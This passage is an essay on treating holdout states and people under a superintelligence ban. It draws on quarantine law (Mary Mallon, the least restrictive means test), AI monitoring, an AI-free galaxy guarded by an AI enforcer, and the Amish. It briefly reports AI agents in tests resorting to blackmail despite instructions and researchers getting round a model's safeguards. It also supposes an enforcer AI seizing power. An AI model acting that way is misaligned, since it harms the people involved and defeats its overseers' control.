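The paper discusses AI agents that work for governments, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such an agent would obey its government except where an order would break a particular treaty. For example, if a state had promised not to attack foreign power grids, its agent would refuse an official's order to attack one. If other states could verify that the agent was built this way, they would need fewer intrusive inspections. The paper concedes that this is technically difficult, since AI agents in tests have resorted to blackmail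 even after their instructions forbade it.

Unlike an AI police force, these agents restrain only the government that deploys them, which has agreed to the treaty. They do nothing to a country that stayed out, and that country's own agents remain free to ignore the treaty. The paper bases the idea's legitimacy on the consent of states and acknowledges that outsiders may consider some treaties unjust. It mentions one way to reach countries that stay out, which is to admit foreign AI agents to a market only if they meet certain standards.

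The idea could even protect holdouts. If members of the draft treaty used such agents in their armed forces, the agents would refuse to help annex the republic, because Article XII forbids annexation. The paper also suggests that agents could make it almost impossible to revoke a promise to share the benefits of AI. Members could use this to guarantee the republic's access to computing power. But the agents would apply the treaty as written, including its presumption that a large training run aims at superintelligence, even though the republic had no part in writing it.

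### The holdouts of late 2026

Most of the countries now asking for international control of AI are not building the most powerful systems. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), issued on 21 September, lists leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. The United States and China did not join. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) described the call as a demand for binding safety measures. The leaders ask for mandatory testing of new models, but they only ask UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The call contains no ban and no penalty for staying out. The leaders also ask governments to strengthen oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI, a goal that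 would be hard to reconcile with denying chips to outsiders.

President Trump told the General Assembly the next day that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China has its own project, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. Apart from the two countries' new channel for AI incidents, the United States has shown little willingness to work with China on AI safety. The draft treaty therefore lacks both members of its Executive Council, the United States and China.

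MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have issued more declarations but have not reached such an agreement. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from 10 November, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

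If the 20 countries wrote their own treaty, the United States and China would be its holdouts, and the penalties in the draft would be useless against them. American companies design most AI chips, so the 20 could hardly deny chips to the United States, and nobody could safely bomb data centres in either country. But the United States can already deny AI to others. In June 2026 an American export-control order cut off access to two of Anthropic's most powerful models after researchers got round the safeguards on one of them. Access began to return on 30 June. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports mixed reactions from allied governments, which had seen how quickly the United States could cut off a frontier model.

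Uppsala University proposes that mid-sized countries reduce this dependence by pooling their chips, energy, researchers and data to build their own competitive models. If the United States and China signed the draft treaty and the mid-sized countries did not, the joint project would be a lawful target under Article XII.

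## Mary Mallon: quarantine and the least restrictive means

Health departments also have to act against people who may endanger others without meaning any harm. Officials may restrict such a person only if no milder measure would protect the public. This rule, known as the least restrictive means test, is stricter than anything in the draft ban on superintelligence. Courts developed the test slowly, and too late to help Mary Mallon, a cook whom New York City confined for a total of 26 years.

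### A cook who felt perfectly well

In August and September 1906, six of the eleven people in a rented summer house at Oyster Bay, on Long Island, caught typhoid. The owner worried about finding new tenants and hired George Soper, an engineer who investigated epidemics. Soper ruled out the water, the milk and the clams, then learned that the family had hired a new cook, Mary Mallon, about three weeks before the outbreak. Soper recounts in *Typhoid Mary* (1919) that typhoid had broken out in seven of the eight families Mallon was known to have worked for in ten years. He linked her to 26 cases and one death in all.

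Mallon carried typhoid bacteria without being ill. Cooking kills the bacteria, so most of her dishes were probably safe. Soper blamed the Oyster Bay outbreak on ice cream with fresh peaches that she had cut up by hand.

He expected her to welcome an explanation, but their first meeting ended within minutes at the basement door. At the second, he asked for samples of her urine, faeces and blood. She refused, and pointed out that a former employer had rewarded her for helping his household through an outbreak. Her disbelief was reasonable at the time. Robert Koch, a founder of microbiology, had originally taught that healthy people do not carry the microbe that causes a disease. He soon changed his mind, but according to *Invisible epidemics*, the wider public became aware of healthy carriers through the newspaper reports about Mallon.

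In March 1907, Sara Josephine Baker, a health department doctor, took Mallon to a hospital with the help of several police officers. The department's laboratory found typhoid bacteria in most of her samples, but found none for more than four weeks that autumn. Mallon later sent samples to a private laboratory, which found none.

Mallon denied that she was giving people typhoid, rather than claiming a right to do so, and she could not check the department's evidence for herself. An island republic that believed its data centre was harmless would be in a similar position. Tests that it could repeat might persuade it otherwise, but an offer of better terms would not.

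### What the city could have tried

The department moved Mallon to a hospital on North Brother Island in the East River and kept her there without a hearing. When she asked a court to free her in 1909, Justice Erlanger expressed sympathy but ruled that the court must protect the community, according to *The Budapest Congress*, a medical news column of the time.

Mallon could infect people through food, but hardly by walking past them in the street. The city could have banned her from cooking and paid her the difference between a cook's wages and what she could earn in other work. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, it would have owed her something like this, because the ban would have taken away her livelihood to protect other people. The payment would probably also have cost less than keeping and testing her on an island.

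In 1910 a new health commissioner released Mallon on her promise not to handle food and to report regularly. This was milder than quarantine, but she was not paid to give up cooking. She worked as a laundress for much less than she had earned as a cook, then disappeared. Better pay might have kept her out of kitchens, but this is uncertain because she still did not believe her cooking was dangerous.

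In early 1915, typhoid infected 25 people at the Sloane Hospital for Women in Manhattan, where Mallon had been cooking as "Mrs. Brown". Soper concluded that she had knowingly risked lives. The false name shows that she knew others considered her dangerous, but not that she agreed with them. Still, she had broken her promise, which gave the city good reason to doubt any measure that depended on her cooperation and made her second confinement much easier to justify than her first.

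The length of Mallon's quarantine is harder to justify. Mullenneaux notes that she remained on the island for 23 years, until she died in 1938. From 1918 the department let her take day trips to the mainland, so it evidently thought she could move around the city safely. She also worked in the island hospital's laboratory. The city could have given her a similar job on the mainland and checked regularly that she was still doing it.

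### The carriers who went home

Soper estimated that 2 to 3 per cent of people who caught typhoid became chronic carriers. The disease killed 13,000 people in the United States in 1906, according to Gavi, which funds vaccines. If about one patient in ten died, 130,000 people caught typhoid that year and roughly 3,000 of them became carriers, too many for any city to confine.

New York knew of more than 400 carriers by the time Mallon died and let nearly all of them live at home. The historian Judith Walzer Leavitt compares some of their cases in *Typhoid Mary: Captive to the Public's Health* (1996). Health officials linked Tony Labella to more than 100 cases and five deaths but isolated him only briefly. Alphonse Cotils, who owned a bakery and restaurant, broke the ban on handling food, as Mallon had. A judge gave him a suspended sentence in 1924 after he promised to run the business by telephone.

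Soper argued that Mallon lost her claim to sympathy by breaking her promise. The broken promise does not explain why the city confined her in 1907, before she had made it, or why Cotils went home. Leavitt thinks it mattered that Mallon was an unmarried Irish servant with a reputation for bad temper.

In 1919 Chicago confined another carrier, Jennie Barmore, to her own house, a milder restriction than Mallon's quarantine on an island. The Illinois Supreme Court later upheld the order. Barmore could stay with her disabled husband, but the house was a boarding house, and rent from its lodgers had been the couple's only income.

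### How courts developed the test

Some limits on quarantine already existed when Mallon lost her case. In 1900 San Francisco closed off twelve blocks of Chinatown after several deaths that officials attributed to plague. In *Jew Ho v. Williamson*, a federal court found that the boundary left out buildings occupied by white people. It also found that confining some 10,000 people together was more likely to spread plague than stop it, and that officials should have isolated the affected houses.

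Five years later, the US Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine against Henning Jacobson, a pastor who had refused a smallpox vaccination. *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* quotes the state's constitution, which describes society as a compact in which all agree to be governed by certain laws for the common good. Jacobson had made no such agreement. The Court said judges could step in if officials went far "beyond what was reasonably required" for public safety, but this left officials broad discretion.

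The stricter rule came from cases unrelated to infection. In *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down an Arkansas law that made teachers list every organisation they belonged to, because the state could have checked their fitness to teach by narrower means. *Lake v. Cameron* (1966) concerned a confused woman of 60 whom police had found wandering in Washington. An appeals court ordered a search for alternatives to a mental hospital, such as an identity card or nursing at home. In *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972), a federal court in Wisconsin required anyone seeking to commit a patient to show that less drastic measures would not work. Then, in *Greene v. Edwards* (1980), West Virginia's highest court gave a man with tuberculosis the same procedural protections as psychiatric patients.

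In 1984 legal experts meeting in Siracusa, Sicily, included the test in a set of principles for interpreting the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty that North Korea tried to leave. Under the Siracusa Principles, a state must use means no more restrictive than its purpose requires and must prove that a restriction is justified. The principles are not binding but have been very influential in public health.

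In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights applied a similar test to the isolation of a man with HIV. Swedish officials had told him to inform people in close contact with him and to see a doctor regularly. When he failed to comply with some of their instructions, they obtained an order to isolate him in a hospital, according to Lexploria's *Resolution CM/ResDH(2007)58* (2007). He spent about a year and a half there, The Advocate (2005) reported. The judges agreed that HIV was dangerous but ruled unanimously that isolation had not been a last resort. Sweden gave no examples of milder measures that it had shown to be insufficient, according to HHR Guide's *Defining the grounds for compulsory isolation of a patient*. The man's failure to follow some instructions did not prove that every other milder measure would fail. He was believed to have infected another man in 1990,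 four years before he learned that he had HIV, but there was no evidence that he had infected anyone after his diagnosis.

Kaci Hickox, a nurse, came home to the United States in October 2014 after treating Ebola patients in Sierra Leone. New Jersey held her in a tent, and Maine then tried to keep her at home for the rest of Ebola's 21-day incubation period. A Maine judge refused to order this because the state had not proved "by clear and convincing evidence" that it was necessary (Common Dreams, 2014). Hickox had no symptoms and so could not infect anyone. *Maine Judge Rejects Quarantine for Nurse Kaci Hickox* (Sanchez, Shoichet and Karimi, 2014) reports that the judge did require her to accept daily monitoring, coordinate her travel with health officials and report any symptoms at once. He also wrote that people were acting out of a fear that was "not entirely rational" (Associated Press,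 2014).

### Two cases from 2026

In May 2026, American officials took 18 cruise passengers to a quarantine unit in Nebraska after an outbreak of a rare hantavirus killed three people. Officials assured one of them, Angela Perryman, that quarantine was voluntary, and she agreed to stay until 22 May to protect the public. She told the Miami Herald that when she prepared to leave, officials said they would detain her if she used her right to go.

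Lawrence Gostin, a law professor who helped shape the federal quarantine rules, initially thought the evidence for separating the passenger was very strong, according to NHPR's *American passenger feels 'betrayed' by federal order to stay in hantavirus quarantine* (2026). By mid-June she had gone five weeks without symptoms, and Florida had offered to check on her once a day at home. McPhillips reports in *RFK Jr. orders passenger from hantavirus-stricken cruise to remain in quarantine* that the government's own medical reviewer found her confinement was "not the least restrictive available". Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. kept her in quarantine anyway. Gostin then called the decision an egregious violation of her rights, according to the Associated Press' *RFK Jr. overrules experts to keep hantavirus cruise ship passenger in quarantine* (2026).

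Gostin's two opinions are consistent, because a confinement that is necessary in May might no longer be in June. The review failed Perryman because the reviewer could only advise the government that was confining her. She and the other remaining passengers left when the 42 days were over.

The Supreme Court of Canada was more lenient in a case about a closed border. In May 2020, Newfoundland and Labrador refused entry to Kimberley Taylor, whose mother had just died there, under a COVID-19 ban on non-residents. It let her in ten days later. In *Taylor v. Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026), the court agreed that the ban violated her right to move freely but found it justified in a crisis with little scientific certainty. In *Mobility, emergencies, constitutional limits* (2026), Adjara asks whether less intrusive measures, such as quarantine for visitors, could have worked instead.

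The province's supporters had also asked the court to adopt a precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against serious or irreversible harm. The majority declined to make this a separate part of the test. According to BLG's *Extreme circumstances call for extreme measures* (2026), the majority thought the existing test already gave governments enough latitude when evidence was inconclusive.

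### What the test requires

Together, the cases and principles support six requirements:

1. **Real danger.** There must be good evidence that this particular person or group threatens others.
2. **Necessity.** Officials must show that milder measures would not protect people adequately.
3. **Proportion.** The harm they prevent must outweigh the burden they impose.
4. **Equal treatment.** They must treat people who pose the same danger alike.
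5. **Review.** Somebody independent must be able to end the restriction, and must look at it again as the evidence changes.
6. **Support.** Those who benefit must look after the people they restrict and make up for what they lose.

Courts have enforced support less than the other five. Ross Upshur, a Canadian doctor and ethicist, called it reciprocity in 2002 and argued that society owes help to people who bear burdens for public health. Support also makes restrictions work better, since people who will lose their wages have a reason to hide. Perryman spent $4,000 to rent a house in Florida where she could finish her quarantine away from other people, but could not use it.

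### The test applied to the island republic

Suppose the island republic has 100,000 people and rejects the ban on superintelligence. With no restrictions, it has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster over the next ten years. The signatories can add four measures in turn, the last of which would move everyone on the island into guarded camps. All the figures below are invented. The last three columns show how many lives each added measure saves on average, depending on how many people the disaster would kill.

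| Measure added | Remaining risk | Burden on islanders | Disaster kills 1,000 | Disaster kills 1 million | Disaster kills 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1 in 1,000 | Strangers in every data centre, no deaths | 9 | 9,000 | 72 million |
| No advanced chips | 1 in 10,000 | Worse medical AI, 5 deaths | 0.9 | 900 | 7.2 million |
| Sealed border | 1 in 20,000 | No travel and few medicines, 60 deaths | 0.05 | 50 | 400,000 |
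| Confinement | 1 in 25,000 | Life in camps, 300 deaths | 0.01 | 10 | 80,000 |

If the disaster would kill 1,000 people, the signatories may inspect the island but not deny it chips, because that would cause five deaths to prevent about one. If it would kill a million, they may deny the chips but not seal the border. If it would kill everyone on earth, even the camps would prevent far more deaths than they caused.

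Counting only deaths understates the burden because it ignores ten years in a camp. It also overstates how much support helps. If the signatories delivered medicines and cut the deaths from a sealed border to ten, the border would pass at a million deaths. But they would be trapping 100,000 people for a decade to save 40 lives, and many people would still think that wrong.

The table also shows that the test is ambiguous. If it allows a restriction whenever no milder one gives the same protection, the camps pass in every column, because they always remove a little more risk. The judge in Maine and the reviewer in Perryman's case avoided this by asking whether a milder measure was adequate, which requires someone to decide how much risk to accept.

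### When the feared harm is extinction

On these figures, the camps are worth their 300 deaths if they reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 27 million. No one could measure a reduction that small, so an enforcer could justify almost anything by claiming to achieve one. Counting future generations would lower the threshold further.

Someone might accept this conclusion because quarantine law developed in response to diseases that spared most of humanity, and a rule that suits typhoid may be reckless when a mistake would kill everyone. *Taylor* shows that courts already give governments more discretion when the danger is great and the evidence poor. On this view, treating 100,000 people harshly would be a tragedy, but a much smaller one than extinction.

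However, harsh measures also carry tiny chances of catastrophe, which makes the calculation less decisive. Camps might start a war, drive research into hiding, or give an AI enforcer powers that it later used against everyone. If they raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 27 million, they would cancel their own benefit, and nobody could measure that either. When neither effect can be measured, calculation cannot settle the matter, and it becomes more important to demand good evidence about a particular danger.

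Equal treatment offers a more practical limit. Suppose a signatory of the same size, when inspected, also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the disaster, and the other signatories accept this. They can hardly demand that the republic lower its chance to 1 in 25,000. They could answer that a country that rejects the ban is more likely to break it, but they would need evidence, such as the broken promise that New York could cite against Mallon in 1915. They could also impose harsher measures on every country, but they would be much less eager to do that because the measures would apply to them too.

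The Siracusa Principles set another limit by forbidding torture and slavery even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Someone who judges acts only by their results would reject any absolute ban when everyone's survival was at stake. But an enforcer that could suspend every limit by predicting extinction would have no real limits, since holdouts could rarely prove the prediction wrong. A framework should therefore decide in advance how much risk it will accept and apply the same limit to members and holdouts.

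### Whether constant monitoring is milder than confinement

AI could offer an alternative to quarantine. A camera that recognised only Mallon's face and checked only commercial kitchens could have let her live anywhere in New York. The hantavirus passengers provide some evidence that people prefer being watched to being locked up. Ten of the 18 had gone home by mid-June, even though the federal government required round-the-clock oversight there. An AI monitor could be less intrusive than the guards, because it could keep only records of breaches and discard the rest without any human seeing it.

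But those passengers were giving up privacy for a few weeks, until the incubation period ended, while monitoring under a ban on superintelligence would have no such end point. Confinement is also expensive and visible, which limits how many people a government will confine. Cheap monitoring could cover everyone, including the thousands of carriers whom no city could have locked up. It would also be harder to challenge in court, because people who are monitored would have more trouble showing that they are victims than someone confined to an island, as Mallon was. Adamowski (2026), in *Pandemic-Related Cases before the European Court of Human Rights*, finds that the court dismissed many complaints about COVID-19 measures partly because the applicants could not show this.

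Whether monitoring is milder than confinement depends on what the AI watches. Monitoring chips and electricity use is clearly milder, because it would leave the islanders' private lives largely alone. Enforcing a ban on research, such as the one in the draft treaty, could require an AI to read people's notes and listen to their conversations. People monitored that closely may have less privacy than a prisoner who can talk freely with visitors.

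The burden also depends on the person. For someone who objects to AI itself, constant AI monitoring imposes what she refused. Jacobson, by comparison, had to pay $5, but nobody vaccinated him by force. An enforcer could let each person choose between monitoring and confinement. Choosing the lesser evil is not consent, but it would show which one that person found easier to bear. Islanders would choose differently, and those who wanted neither would need a place where they could live without AI and without endangering anyone else.

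## A separate world without AI for those who want one

Islanders who reject both confinement and AI monitoring might accept a home with no AI in it. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, an essay by kh on the online forum LessWrong, proposes giving every person now alive the option of moving to a galaxy that stays free of advanced AI forever. ("Fooming" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself.)

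kh does not expect anyone to get this option, and wrote the essay for people who think a company such as Anthropic could safely let its AI improve itself and then rule for good. Anyone who believes that, kh argues, should also believe that the AI could keep one galaxy safe for people who want nothing to do with it. kh hopes that picturing this job in detail, over trillions of years, will make them less confident.

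### The terms of the offer

People who chose to move would wake up on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible. Many of the people who used to run Earth's hospitals and courts would have stayed behind, so someone would have to find a way to keep these institutions working without them. AI would act in the planet's galaxy only to enforce the ban on AI.

kh suggests relying on the expansion of the universe to isolate a galaxy for people who want to live without AI. If two galaxies are far enough apart, later events in one can never be seen from the other. Nothing outside could affect the settlers' galaxy, and its inhabitants probably could not see what was happening elsewhere. The settlers might have to sleep frozen for a very long time until a suitable galaxy was ready.

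The seal also means that nobody would step in if the inhabitants were about to kill themselves with an engineered virus or set up a fascist government. kh explicitly accepts this, even for a society that tortures on a vast scale.

People would have to choose with as little influence from AI as possible. kh forbids manipulation and wants someone to undo any that has already happened. Ideally, the choice would belong to each person as they were before AGI existed. This would protect their consent far better than the Senate's trade bill protected Rhode Island's, but it is hard to apply fairly. Someone who has lived with AI for twenty years may have good reasons for changing their mind, and consulting only their earlier self would ignore those reasons.

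Granting the request would take a tiny fraction of the reachable galaxies if kh is right that there are about ten for each living person, or roughly 80 billion in total. A million people who moved to one galaxy would be using one of the ten million that an equal division would give them. kh also sets a minimum, saying that a self-improving AI has failed massively unless each living person controls at least a thousandth of an equal share. That is a hundredth of a galaxy, so even at the minimum a hundred people could pool their shares and have a galaxy to themselves.

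### An enforcer that must always stay ahead

The inhabitants would still live under an AI, so "AGI-free" means only that AI plays no part in human life beyond enforcing the ban. In a footnote, kh concedes that the enforcer will probably have to stay more capable than the humans in the galaxy forever. Suppose that after 300 years the settlers' scientists work out how to build a superintelligence. An enforcer no cleverer than they are might miss a hidden laboratory, and one might be enough to end the ban, so the enforcer has to improve as the settlers do.

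Even this single rule would need a lot of interpretation. kh would like the inhabitants to become far more intelligent, if they do it slowly and carefully, and doubts that anyone could write a ban in advance that allowed this. Suppose people replace parts of their brains with electronic components, a few more in each generation, until the components do most of the thinking. At some point the AI enforcing the ban must decide whether a person has become a forbidden machine. kh leaves such decisions to the AI, so the inhabitants would have no legislature or court with power over the most important law in their world.

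*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another online essay, makes a more reassuring comparison to the laws of physics, which humans obey in every detail but which do not coerce their will. An inhabitant who never wanted to build an AI might notice the enforcer no more than gravity. But unlike gravity, the enforcer would be designed, and it would have to decide questions such as whether a brain implant is legal. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By that standard, the settlers would be unfree under even the most restrained enforcer unless something prevented it from doing more.

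The seal removes one possible safeguard, because nobody outside would know if the enforcer broke down or took the galaxy for itself. kh answers that people who would trust an AI to govern the universe can hardly object that it might fail at this smaller job. This is a good answer to those people, but not to a holdout who refuses the framework because she trusts no AI.

### Shorter bans, copies and other changes

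kh also considers banning AI in the galaxy for only 100 or 1,000 years. A temporary ban would be easier to write, because its definition of AI would have to make sense for a limited time, and it would let people reconsider after long thought. But the ban would end on a fixed date whether or not the people then living wanted AI.

In another version, each person could split into two copies, one for each world, so nobody would have to give up AI medicine for everyone's sake or leave friends behind entirely. The copy in the sealed galaxy might still regret moving, and a duplicate's happy life elsewhere would be little comfort. Someone who objects to AI on principle may also object to an AI duplicating her.

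Besides enforcing the ban, the enforcer could prevent unwanted deaths, hand out textbooks and new technologies, or guard a democratic constitution. kh is wary of these additions because each would change human life a great deal, and asks what a guardian AI should do if the people want a different constitution.

kh largely agrees with two objections to the whole idea. One is that a self-improving AI will not preserve the option, whatever its makers intend. The other is that an AI able to preserve it could probably offer people something better. A reader of the essay raises a different worry, that humanity would break up into a million or a billion galaxies according to how much AI each group wanted. The reader would rather protect people from AI where they already live, among other humans.

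### The Old Order Amish

The Old Order Amish live roughly as that reader suggests. They descend from sixteenth-century Swiss Anabaptists and believe that salvation requires life in a church community apart from the world. They reject cars and television, and many of them farm. They have no territory of their own and live under American law with a few exemptions.

The Amish think it sinful not to provide for their own old and poor, so they object both to paying for public insurance and to receiving it. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of such sects from Social Security taxes, provided that they gave up all benefits and their sect looked after its dependants. Requiring them to give up benefits does much to separate conscientious holdouts from strategic ones, because a farmer who only wanted to save money would lose his pension. The AI-free galaxy would discourage strategic holdouts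 in the same way, because those who moved there would give up almost everything AI could provide.

The exemption did not cover employers. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against an Amish carpenter who had hired other Amish and paid no Social Security taxes for them. The tax authorities had demanded more than $27,000. The Court accepted that paying would violate his faith, but it reasoned that no tax system could function if believers could withhold money for whatever their religion condemned, and that exempting an employer would impose his faith on his workers. In 1988, Congress extended the exemption to Amish employers whose workers share their beliefs.

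Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but noticed a weakness in the reasoning. Exempting the Amish would probably save the government money, because they would never claim benefits. The Court's actual worry was having to process countless claims from other people. An AI enforcer that could examine each claim separately would have much less reason to reject a harmless one because of others that might follow.

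The Amish had won a more important exemption ten years earlier, in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). A county court had fined three fathers $5 each for keeping their children, aged 14 and 15, out of high school. State law required attendance until 16. The Amish accepted eight years of school so that children could read the Bible and deal with outsiders. But they believed high school would draw teenagers away from the faith just as they were learning farm work and preparing for baptism. The Court found that another year or two of school would do little for these children and might destroy their community.

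The Court kept the exemption narrow. It said that probably few other groups could make as convincing a case as the Amish, with their three centuries of history. The writer Henry Thoreau, who withdrew to Walden Pond for philosophical reasons, would not have qualified. Many people who refuse AI will resemble Thoreau more than the Amish. kh's proposal is more generous to them, because they would not have to prove to a judge that their reasons were religious.

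Justice William Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked two of the three children what they wanted. Frieda Yoder had testified that she left school because of her religion, but Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy had not testified. Douglas wrote that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and would have to break with Amish tradition to become one. A 1968 survey had counted 256 Amish children of school age in Wisconsin, so asking them all would not have been difficult. The majority replied that the state had prosecuted the parents and had never claimed they were keeping unwilling children at home.

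Amish teenagers can choose whether to join the church, which baptises only those who ask for it, usually in late adolescence. Douglas cited a researcher's finding that 30 per cent left one Pennsylvania church, and reports of up to 50 per cent elsewhere. In *The Amish* (2013), Donald Kraybill and two colleagues put the share who stay at about 85 per cent. Young people may stay because they like the life, or because eight years of school have not prepared them for any other. The church shuns people who leave after baptism, but generally not those who leave before it.

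### North Sentinel Island

India forbids outsiders to come within five kilometres of North Sentinel Island, in its Andaman Islands, and nobody knows what the people there call themselves, according to Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India’s last ‘uncontacted’ tribe* (2026). The islanders never applied for this exemption from contact. The Indian government estimates that there are 50 of them, while CBS News' *U.S. tourist arrested after bringing Diet Coke to remote tribe* puts the number at about 150.

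The exclusion zone is based on India's *Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956*, which describes the peoples it protects as "socially and economically backward". Officials told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, that outsiders need a permit to enter the tribal reserves and may not acquire land there. The main danger from contact is disease. Survival International, which campaigns for indigenous peoples, says that contact with outsiders reduced the population of the Great Andamanese, who lived on nearby islands, by as much as 99 per cent.

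Government anthropologists occasionally landed with coconuts between 1986 and 2004, but officials now watch from a distance. In 2018 the islanders shot dead John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had slipped past the patrols. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Mykhailo Viktorovych Polyakov* reports that the authorities gave up trying to recover his body because further contact might endanger the islanders. In March 2025 Polyakov, an American who makes videos, blew a whistle offshore for an hour, then landed for five minutes and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke. He served 25 days in jail and paid a fine of 15,000 rupees (about $161). In May 2026 he published his video of the visit.

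India's rule restricts outsiders, not the islanders, so it needs the islanders' agreement much less than a ban on their own conduct would. After the 2004 tsunami, one islander fired arrows at a helicopter that had come to check on them, which made the wishes of at least some islanders fairly clear. But nobody knows whether a sick child on the island, who does not know that antibiotics exist, would rather leave.

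Anstice Justin, an anthropologist who took part in the government's visits, told Arab News that carefully regulated meetings could help the islanders by warning them about intruders. In an interview with The Hindu, M. Sasikumar of the Anthropological Survey of India, who helped draft a policy on the islanders, emphasised watching them without contact.

The experience of the neighbouring Jarawa supports caution, because it suggests that helping one child can expose everyone he returns to to disease. In 1996 villagers found a Jarawa boy with a broken leg, and doctors treated him for months in the islands' capital. After he went home, groups of Jarawa began to visit nearby settlements, and in 1999 measles broke out among them. A minister told parliament that officials had recorded 19 confrontations with the Jarawa in ten years but only one with the Sentinelese, according to NDTV's *1 Confrontational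 Incident Reported With Sentinelese In 10 Years* (2019). The comparison is rough, because the Jarawa are more numerous and a main road runs through their reserve.

Isolated peoples also depend for protection on governments that can change their policies. In 2022 India approved a port, an airport and a town on Great Nicobar, partly on land it had reserved for the Shompen, another isolated people. An AI bound to a fixed text might uphold such protections more reliably, but it would enforce any bad terms in the text just as reliably.

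### What a right to leave can do

Nozick devoted the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* to a world of many communities. He admitted in the preface that a minimal state may seem "pale and unexciting", but argued that its structure is the part of utopian thought that deserves to survive.

Robert Nozick's argument starts with a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world and choose who lives in it, but everyone in that world can leave and create their own. A tyrant's world would soon empty, because his subjects could create an identical one without him. A world lasts if none of its inhabitants would exchange it for another lasting world. Similarly, if a doctor makes a village $30,000 a year better off, the villagers will not pay her more than that, but they cannot pay her much less either, because another village would make a better offer. Economists say that an arrangement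 is in the "core" if no group could do better by breaking away.

People in the real world cannot create their neighbours, and moving costs money, so Nozick settles for voluntary communities under a minimal state. A community may be as strict as it likes with its members if they can leave. He leaves open what people owe a community that paid for their education. He finds the case of children even harder, because they need to learn what other ways of life exist, but their community may think it essential that they don't.

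The sealed galaxy matches Nozick's model only at the moment the settlers choose it. Once nobody can leave, its rulers no longer have to treat people well enough to keep them.

Chandran Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), compares a good society to a sea of islands, each under its own authority and none entitled to reform the others. He bases this on freedom of conscience. Members must be free to leave, but their community need not make leaving easy or prepare children for life elsewhere. In a 1992 article, he acknowledged that the freedom to leave means little without a wider society willing to take people in. The settlers' galaxy would have no such society within reach.

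Susan Moller Okin replied to arguments of this kind in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002). In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry earlier and grow up believing that they belong at home, so those with the most reason to leave are the least able to. Okin also thought it unfair to make a woman choose between equal treatment and everyone she loves.

Kukathas answers that a government strong enough to correct every community would be more dangerous than the bad communities. That is a good reason not to create such a power, but in kh's galaxy it already exists. It would observe a child being abused and not intervene, because its makers instructed it to enforce only one rule. The danger Kukathas feared would come from giving it more rules, especially vague ones. A narrow duty to transport anyone who asks to leave would add much less to its power than a duty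 to make family life fair.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, proposed something similar in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). People who disagree about how to live each get an island, and a central government keeps the islands from attacking one another and guarantees everyone's right to leave. He recognised that children need special protection because they did not choose the island where they grow up. His central government resembles the two-rule framework with a right to leave added.

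### Who may open the door for a child

kh's option belongs to people alive today. Their descendants in the galaxy would never receive it, and they might greatly outnumber the people who did. Suppose a million settlers accept a ban of 1,000 years, and a million children are born in each of the next forty generations. If one child in ten would rather have left, four million people would spend their lives in a world they did not want, four times as many as chose it.

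kh could reply that parents have always had children in a world without advanced AI, and nobody thinks they wronged them. But a child who died of leukaemia in 1950 died because nobody knew how to save her. In the galaxy, a child might die of a disease that AI had cured elsewhere, because her great-grandparents had chosen a place the cure could not reach. The settlers would remember the outside world, so she might even have heard of the cure.

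Parents are the obvious people to decide for a small child, but their authority has limits. Even in the Amish case, the U.S. Supreme Court said the state could restrict parents whose decisions endangered a child's health or safety. That reasoning supports kh's variant, in which AI prevents unwanted deaths, at least for children too young to refuse. A family that objected could still live without AI otherwise.

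The child should eventually decide whether to leave for good. Douglas thought that 14-year-olds were mature enough for a court to hear, but they may not be mature enough to give up their families forever. An enclave could let them leave provisionally at 16, for example, and make a final decision at 21. People who had left earlier could run the place where these young people stayed, so that no AI had to persuade anyone. The right to leave would still do little for someone who could not read or had never heard of it, so the enclave would also have to teach every child that the outside exists.

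Some settlers would object that this ruins what they came for, because their children would grow up knowing that AI could give them an easier life. They have a point, since a community that loses many of its young people may not survive. But the Amish have kept most of their children for generations while living beside highways and shopping centres. If an enclave could last only by hiding the alternative from its children, the fact that they stayed would not show that they wanted to.

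### Freedom or quarantine

Choosing to live in a sealed galaxy is like entering a monastery under permanent vows. Liberal societies let people take such vows but generally also let them leave. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people cannot use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because doing so would give up the freedom that justified leaving the choice to them. A settler who changed her mind after a week could object on similar grounds, however carefully the AI had asked her beforehand.

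The settlers' grandchildren would have a stronger claim to leave than the settlers themselves. Unlike Mary Mallon, who was quarantined because she carried typhoid, they would not endanger anyone outside. Keeping AI out requires control over what enters the settlers' world, not over who leaves it. Letting people leave but not enter would work nearly as well as closing the border in both directions, and would be less restrictive.

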